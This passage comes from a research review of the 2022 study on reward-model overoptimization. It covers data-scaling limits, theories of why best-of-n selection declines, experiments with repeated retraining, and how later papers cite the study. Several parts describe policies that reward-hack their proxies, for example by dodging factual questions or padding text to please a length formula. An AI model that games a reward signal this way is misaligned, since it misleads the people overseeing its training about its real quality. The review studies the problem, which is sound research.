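The underlying model draws each answer's gold score independently from the same normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any other answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) in expectation, which has the same form as the second limit.

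Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get near this limit. They use M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this would rank 774 answers. When both the KL budget and the dataset are large, this policy gains at least 71% of the maximum.

According to the formula, extra data helps very slowly. If p were 1%, 100,000 comparisons would support about 7.6 nats of optimization and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Another 100,000 would add 0.7 nats and raise the maximum gain by less than 5%.

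To test the pattern, the researchers ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama family. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Because they came from a different family, they were less likely than the 2022 proxies to share their gold model's errors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, making 300 pairs per prompt.

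The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL of 8.0 nats). They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n. They repeated the analysis with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which weights each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to e^(proxy score/λ) without training the policy. In some runs, they drew the labels at random according to the gold model's preference probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them.

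They then fitted four simple formulas to the peak scores of ten proxies per setting, each with a free intercept and slope. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
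| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fits better, and the difference is statistically significant but small.

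This range of data makes the two formulas hard to distinguish, because √log M is nearly a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If both formulas are scaled to agree at the two ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Both fits also benefit from a free intercept, which the theoretical limit lacks. The fits therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more than they support the square root.

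The researchers increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the gain could come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons. The test prompts were also new, so none of the answers being ranked had appeared in the comparisons. Taken literally, Aouad and colleagues' model would predict no gain in this case, because it assumes that a comparison carries no information about other answers. They use p as a rough substitute for a real reward model's ability to generalize, and they describe the selection problem as an analogy for training.

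The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. The proof assumes that the proxy score is the best estimate of the gold score given the comparisons. The average proxy score then equals the average gold score, so further optimization can never do harm. The attainable gain levels off once K exceeds what the data can support, and nothing in the model corresponds to β. The experiments found each peak by checking the gold scores, which a developer working with real people could not do cheaply. The experiments also stopped at about 8 nats, whereas reinforcement learning can go much further.

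### Why best-of-n can turn harmful

Other researchers have studied the decline itself, mostly for best-of-n because it is easier to analyze. Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks answers. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u, where u = 0.99 means that the proxy scores an answer above 99% of the others. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a known identity:

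average quality of the best-of-n answer = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the weight n × u^(n−1) shifts toward the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can turn downward only if Q does, and that it cannot have more turning points than Q. A proxy whose top-ranked answers are slightly worse than those just below them will therefore produce a single peak, like the one in the 2022 parabola.

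*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the stronger result that best-of-n has at most one turning point whenever true quality is bounded. This seems too strong, because if true quality rose, fell and rose again at widely separated ranks, the quality of best-of-n outputs would also rise, fall and rise again as n increased.

Under this analysis, the 2022 study's parabola could have failed beyond n = 1,000. The result depends mainly on the top 0.1% of answers at n = 1,000, but on roughly the top 0.002% at n = 60,000, so two proxies could give the same results up to n = 1,000 and very different ones after that. The parabola's successful prediction shows that the proxies' errors changed smoothly at the highest ranks.

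Independent normal noise cannot make Q turn down, as the regressional model already implied. But Gui and colleagues show that normal noise is enough if the proxy's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, because a very high proxy score is then more likely to belong to a bad answer with a huge error. In their simulations of this case, quality fell by as much as 1.9 standard deviations between its peak and n = 512, leaving it below the quality of a randomly chosen answer. In one setting where best-of-n failed, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

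A formula by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, gives a rough location for the turn. It applies to problems with right and wrong answers, where the proxy scores of each group follow a normal distribution. Right answers have the higher average, but wrong answers have the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

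n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.3, the formula gives n ≈ 260. Lowering the larger spread to 1.25 raises n to about 3,000. As with the peaks in the 2022 curves, a small change in the proxy can move the turning point a long way.

In this account, the difference in averages plays a role like that of α, and the difference in spreads plays a role like that of β, but the similarity is limited to these roles. The formula gives the point where the two groups are equal, which is not exactly the peak. It also describes accuracy, which levels off near zero when n is very large, whereas a parabola falls without limit.

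Mroueh comes closest to the algebra of the parabola, with the limit

gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δK′

The first term is proportional to d, and the second resembles βd². But Mroueh gets the second term by assuming that the proxy overrates answers more as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the decline is an assumption, not a result. Also, K′ is the KL divergence of a different policy, the one that would be best for the gold score. The limit applies to reinforcement learning, for which the 2022 study did not find a parabola. Mroueh's limit for best-of-n, which assumes that the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed size, keeps rising with n.

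These theories show how a decline can happen, and some of them predict a single peak. None explains why the gold score should follow a quadratic in d, or why α and β should change with the logarithm of the proxy's size. On public data with 32 answers per prompt, Gui and colleagues found declines only in code generation, though most of the 2022 proxies needed far more than 32 answers to reach their peak.

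### The unexplained logarithm

No theory appears to produce the term βd ln d for reinforcement learning. A good theory of the ideal policy might not help, because the ideal policy behaves much like best-of-n. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, best-of-n and the idealized form of reinforcement learning gave almost identical fits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the ideal but PPO did not. If PPO reached the ideal policy at each KL, the 2022 study should have found similar curves for PPO and best-of-n. The logarithm probably reflects the path PPO takes during training, including changes that increase KL without affecting the score.

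It is also possible that the true curve contains no logarithm. In 2022 a power law with a small exponent fitted the same data, and Rafailov and colleagues later found that a quadratic in d described direct preference methods about as well as the logarithmic curve did. The first step would be to measure gold scores precisely enough to tell these formulas apart.

Recent experiments with reinforcement learning don't always show a clear decline in the gold score. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty. Their gold score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score leveled off. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. From its peak to the end of training, the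 gold score fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations.

This is compatible with the 2022 curve, which is nearly flat around its peak, since a penalty can stop a policy before it goes far past the peak. But the answers still got worse in important ways while the gold score was flat. Policies trained against one of the proxies learned to avoid factual questions, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. They left 67% to 98% of these questions unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before training.

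### Repeated retraining in practice

Gao and colleagues used the logarithmic curve to predict that k rounds of retraining would add βd ln k to the gold score, but they did not test this. Wolf and colleagues came closest to testing it. They used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter gold model, a policy with 410 million parameters and proxies with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most variants with eight different random seeds.

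In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats, meaning the policy had become worse than the initial policy. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial policy kept a positive score even at high KL. The best of these variants trained the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and its advantage was largest between 50 and 200 nats.

That proxy had four times as much data by the last round, which could explain much of its improvement. But a variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, no more than the first proxy had, also did far better than the first round. Its improvement must have come from training on more relevant answers. This supports the idea that unfamiliar answers cause much of the decline, although the variant had only four runs.

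The study's formula describes a different procedure, in which each round continues from the policy that the last one produced. Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they did this. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with a new proxy each time. Wolf and colleagues thought this happened because the policy's answers had become less varied, which left later rounds little to learn from.

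Starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting policy and its final one worked better, and scores improved steadily. With the smaller proxy, these policies still did not catch up with the ones that restarted from the beginning, and the method could not recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

The failure of continued training does not refute the formula, because the rounds were too long. The formula divides a fixed distance into k short rounds, each of which should stop while the gold score is still rising. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough for the first one to do damage. Under the formula, a round that goes far enough also ends with a loss, and repeating it increases the loss. The experiment does, however, cast doubt on the assumption that α and β stay constant. A policy that has lost its variety has less to gain per unit of d,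 and a new proxy does not return it to its starting state.

The shape of the improvement is also inconclusive. In the restarted variants, gains leveled off after about three rounds, but the formula's ln k term also slows, adding 0.69βd from round one to two, 0.41βd from two to three, and 0.29βd from three to four. Four rounds are too few to distinguish logarithmic growth from a ceiling. The restarted policies also do not build up distance from one round to the next, so their improvement came from better proxies, whereas the formula assumes that the proxies never improve. A proper test would need a series of short rounds, each continuing from the last and stopping before its peak, with α and β measured every time.

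## What citing papers say the study found

Many papers cite the 2022 study without using its curves or its simulated judge. They sum up its result in a sentence or two, usually while reviewing earlier work, and readers who never open the study rely on that summary. The works compared with the study here were hand-picked from 2025 and 2026, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but can't be used to estimate how common those mistakes are. They include surveys, textbooks, papers on new training methods, and experiments in law and robotics, but no technical reports on commercial models.

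A summary counts as accurate if the study's evidence supports it as written, loose if it leaves out an important qualification, and wrong if it reports a finding the study did not make. Authors often cite several works for one sentence, so a sentence can be wrong about this study but right about the others.

### "True quality eventually falls"

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) summarize the finding well in *Better Call Reward*. They write that with PPO and a learned reward model, true reward rises with the KL budget, peaks and then degrades while the proxy keeps improving. Only the term "true reward" is imprecise, because the score that fell came from a gold model with 6 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues did not ask people whether the answers had become worse.

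Other authors avoid this problem with careful wording. Luo and colleagues accurately describe overoptimization as a decline in "a gold or held-out metric". *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rewards based on written grading criteria, also accurately cites the study for overoptimization in "both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning" with reward models trained on preferences. Clark notes that the study's setting was synthetic in *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that capable AI systems may have an incentive to weaken human oversight.

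*PIRA* (2025), a paper on training reward models, cites the study for policies that reach high proxy scores "while degrading true alignment with human intent". This description of the study is wrong, because Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and human intent as the main thing their setup leaves out. A policy in their experiment could even lose gold score by writing answers that people would like better.

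The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimization by a decline in quality "as measured by held-out evaluations or human judgment". This definition suits a textbook because developers have no gold model and must use one of those two measures. It does not describe the 2022 curves, because the gold model had also supplied the labels that the proxy was trained on and so was not an independent check.

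### The same pattern in other experiments

Some authors cite the study and then report a similar pattern in their own results. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) credits the study with the pattern "for learned reward models" and separately describes its own results with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

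The resemblance is weaker in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), where accuracy stagnated instead of rising and then falling. Its policies trained on problems from a mathematics competition, with process reward models scoring each step of a solution. The policies earned scores above 0.9, but less than 4% of their answers were correct.

| Work | Proxy | Measure of quality | Result |
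|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned reward model | Gold model's score | Rose, then fell |
| *Rubric Dropout*, medical task | Rubric | Separate medical benchmark | Rose, then fell |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | Learned reward model | Average of two gold models | Rose, then leveled off |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Process reward model | Correct answers | Stayed below 4% |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Formula for legal style | Correct answers | Fell from 50% to 7% |

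Sahoo and Shenk report "the same qualitative trade off" as the 2022 study. Their proxy was a formula that rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length, not a learned reward model. After training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters answered only 7% of 320 yes-or-no legal questions correctly, mostly because it stopped giving an answer in the required form. The formula rewarded texts of up to about 308 words, but they cut every text off at 256 tokens. The model wrote up to that limit, so the cutoff removed its answer, which came on the last line.

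The researchers also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterward it got about 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03. Although accuracy fell sharply, the true reward barely changed because the model also gave far fewer wrong answers. This reward stayed roughly flat during training, without the initial rise seen in the 2022 study.

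Wang, Du and colleagues loosen the definition of overoptimization itself. They cite the study for optimization that raises proxy reward "without raising true quality", whereas Gao and colleagues used the term for optimization that makes the true objective worse. The difference matters because the newer experiment found mostly a plateau. To describe it, Wang, Du and colleagues use a "capture index":

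capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

An index of 0 means the whole gain in proxy score is real, and 1 means none of it is. The researchers' policies ended between 0.41 and 0.66. The index rises above 1 only when the gold score drops below its starting value, so a policy can be well past its peak gold score and still have an index below 1. The researchers therefore measure the loss since the peak separately.

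### Goodhart's law as a guarantee

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the boldest summary. It says that the study's result "proves Goodhart's law" and that the decline is "a structural guarantee when optimizing compressed objectives". The survey uses "compressed objectives" to mean simple scores that stand in for complicated human goals.

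It is wrong to say that every imperfect proxy must make the gold score decline. An experiment with one gold model and one family of proxies can show that a decline happens, but not that it always will. The study's own model of regressional Goodhart with normal noise is a counterexample, because its expected gold score never falls.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler counterexample:

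proxy = true reward + c

When every proxy score is off by the same constant c, the proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling can't systematically make them worse. The effect of optimization depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the kinds of answers that optimization selects. The paper includes a drawing of the usual curve. According to the caption, the drawing shows no experimental data, and other proxies may behave differently.

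The two works also report different findings from a 2025 paper by Khalaf and colleagues on reward hacking in best-of-n and similar methods. In the survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues cite it to show that an initial improvement followed by a decline is "inevitable for a broad class of such methods". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites it for four possible outcomes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The longer list is more useful because it shows that the result depends on the proxy.

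Wang, Tian and colleagues also cite the study to explain the decline. They write that strong optimization pushes the policy toward answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the proxy becomes unreliable. This citation is loose because it presents an interpretation as a finding. Gao and colleagues expected unfamiliar answers to be the main cause but did not test this, and they dropped the explanation from the conference version.

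### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

According to Tiwari and colleagues, the study found that larger reward models "delay but do not prevent degradation". "Delay" fairly describes the reinforcement learning results, since the gold score peaked at a higher KL with larger proxy models.

"Do not prevent" is accurate for the sizes tested, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters, half as many as the gold model, but it is loose as a general rule about reward models. Beyond those sizes, the claim rests on the formula, which predicts a decline for any β above zero. In the invented example with α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 55 nats. If β were 0.05, the peak would be at nearly 9 million nats, which no realistic training run would reach. Optimizing against a proxy identical to the gold model would never lower the gold score.

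Tiwari and colleagues ran their own test of how size affects robustness by searching for short strings of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. With 100 tokens, they raised the average score given by the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. Their largest increase with the 7-billion-parameter version was from 0.29 to 0.35. The result agrees with the 2022 trend, but the test compares only two sizes and uses deliberate attacks instead of ordinary optimization.

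Wang, Tian and colleagues claim more broadly in their survey that the pattern is "remarkably consistent across different alignment methods and model sizes". That would be fair for reward model size in the 2022 study, but it is too broad for the field as a whole. AlpacaFarm's tests showed no decline when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels, and Wang, Du and colleagues found mostly a plateau. The pattern also depends on the amount of data, since the gold score in the 2022 study barely improved with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, leaving little improvement to lose.

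Aouad and colleagues write that the study varied the size of the dataset but did "not identify an explicit scaling law in that dimension". They also quote the study's statement that the trends with data size are "not as cleanly described" as those with reward model size.

*RePO* (2025), which introduces a direct preference method, describes the finding more loosely, treating α and β as constants that depend on the reward model's dataset size and number of parameters. Gao and colleagues wrote only that the coefficients "may depend" on them, and for reinforcement learning they found α nearly independent of the number of parameters.

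Authors also cite the study for its findings on policy size. Wolf and colleagues write that policy size made no difference to the curve's shape "in their setting", and use this to support their choice of a policy with 410 million parameters. "In their setting" is a helpful qualification, but the summary is loose. The study's two policies did peak at almost the same KL, but the larger one gained less from optimization. The smaller one had 1.2 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a policy a third of that size.

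*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) does not stretch the study's findings in this way. It correctly cites the 2022 study for the divergence between proxy and true reward, and a different paper, by Pan and colleagues, for the claim that the divergence "grows with the capability of the optimizer". The 2022 study does not support the second claim, since its comparison of policies found no such growth.

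### Formulas for the gap

The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues also credits the study with showing that the gap between proxy and true reward grows according to "predictable functional forms". This is wrong, because the study's two formulas describe only the gold score. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so they had none for the gap between the two.

Suppose a researcher predicts a gold score of 1.0 and a proxy score of 2.0, and therefore a gap of 1.0. If the gold prediction is right but the actual proxy score is 2.3, the gap is 1.3, or 30% larger than predicted. The actual gap would probably be larger than predicted, not smaller, because the study's fits underestimated the proxy score when extended to higher KL.

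Wang, Du and colleagues write more vaguely that proxy reward diverges from true reward "in predictable ways". This claim is easier to defend, because the study did predict one of the two rewards.

Two papers adapt the study's mathematics to new measurements. *RePO* applies the scaling laws to its own training runs, but it replaces the gold score with GPT-4 win rates, as the 2024 study of direct preference methods did, and replaces d, the square root of KL, with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers. The margin measures how strongly the policy favors one answer over another, while d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Unlike d, the margin can be negative. The fitted α and β therefore can't be compared with the 2022 values. The fit uses the study's formula but isn't evidence that the original law holds for RePO.

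Sahoo and Shenk propose a "Regret Gap" that they describe as "in the spirit of" the 2022 study:

Regret Gap = gain in proxy reward − α × gain in true reward

This is a fair description, because Gao and colleagues also used the gap between proxy and gold scores to measure how far a policy had exploited the proxy. But α means something different here. It converts true reward into the units of the proxy, and the researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together during that period. If the rewards are unrelated then, the estimate will be near zero, and the Regret Gap will mostly measure the rise in the proxy. This is a concern in their experiment, because the correlation between the two rewards hovered around zero.

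### The KL penalty and retraining

The study found that the KL penalty brought no gain in gold score at a given KL. This finding is easy to get wrong because the penalty is a standard defense against overoptimization, but none of the sampled works cites the study as evidence that the penalty is a remedy. *PIRA* cites the study for the problem, and a 2023 paper by Moskovitz and colleagues for methods that limit how far the policy moves. It does not mention that the 2022 study had tested such a limit, so a reader could easily assume that the study supports those methods.

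Wang, Du and colleagues think the penalty explains why their gold scores leveled off instead of falling, but they base this on their own experiments. In an exploratory run with a weak penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. The evidence is thin, since the drop in their main runs, which used a coefficient of 0.005, ranged from zero to 0.10.

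Even if they are right, their explanation does not conflict with the 2022 result, which compared policies at the same KL. A penalty also does not always stop a policy in time. Sahoo and Shenk used a penalty coefficient of 0.02, and their model's accuracy still collapsed.

Both sampled works that discuss repeated retraining correctly cite Wolf and colleagues, who ran the experiment. The 2022 study calculated the benefit of retraining but did not test it. Wang, Du and colleagues write that retraining reduces overoptimization "over rounds with diminishing gains". The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes the gains as diminishing "inherently", which four rounds of retraining cannot establish.

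### Claims the study did not make

Some citations have little to do with the experiment. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list ways policies exploit reward models, including long answers, markdown formatting and emojis. They cite the 2022 study together with the ensemble papers by Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues.

The 2022 study is the wrong source for claims about which features of an answer raise its score. Gao and colleagues measured average scores and did not catalog the features that raised them. The closest they came was a footnote in the preprint about overlong answers in other experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues are a better source because they documented longer summaries and a large increase in answers written as lists.

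Huang, Xia and colleagues cite the study again for "reward model training", one of the standard steps of RLHF. The study trained many reward models, but with an established method, so the earlier work by Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues would be a more natural reference.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) cites the study for overoptimization but mixes up what is being optimized. It explains the term as reward models "excessively optimized to narrow evaluation metric", such as accuracy on a single benchmark. In the 2022 study, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. A reward model that does well on one benchmark and badly elsewhere is a real but different problem with a different remedy, and broader tests could reveal it before anyone trains a policy. Overoptimization can ruin a policy even when the reward model did well on ordinary test data, because the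 policy's answers change during training. The survey's next sentence, about policies that "hack" the reward signal, is closer to what the study measured.

### Plots, schematics and the Goodhart categories

Surveys and textbooks often present the study's findings as a plot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls reward hacking, or overoptimization, the best-known challenge for reward models and reprints the study's main plot, which has separate curves for reward models of different sizes. The caption cites the plot as the first figure of the 2023 paper, but it is the first figure only in the 2022 preprint.

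Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) redraws the curve as a schematic and names the gold-standard reward model, which helps students understand that a model was judging the answers. The schematic is enough to explain the basic idea, but it can't show how much optimization a particular reward model could take, which is what the study set out to measure.

The sampled works also differ in how much of the study they use. Wolf and colleagues and Wang, Du and colleagues build on its design with a gold model and proxies, Aouad and colleagues take up its unanswered question about data, and *RePO* uses its formula. Others cite it mainly as support for Goodhart's law. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, describe the decline in true performance as "a phenomenon formalized as Goodhart's Law", citing the 2022 study. This is imprecise, since the law is decades older and the study contributed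 a measurement of it in one setting. Sahoo and Shenk more accurately cite Charles Goodhart for the law and the study for how it appears in reinforcement learning.

None of the citing sentences mentions the regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial categories. Wang, Du and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, but in a separate discussion of economics and oversight, for the general idea of describing alignment through variants of Goodhart's law. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues comes closest to the study's own use of the categories. Its explanation of the decline is essentially extremal Goodhart, though it doesn't use that name.
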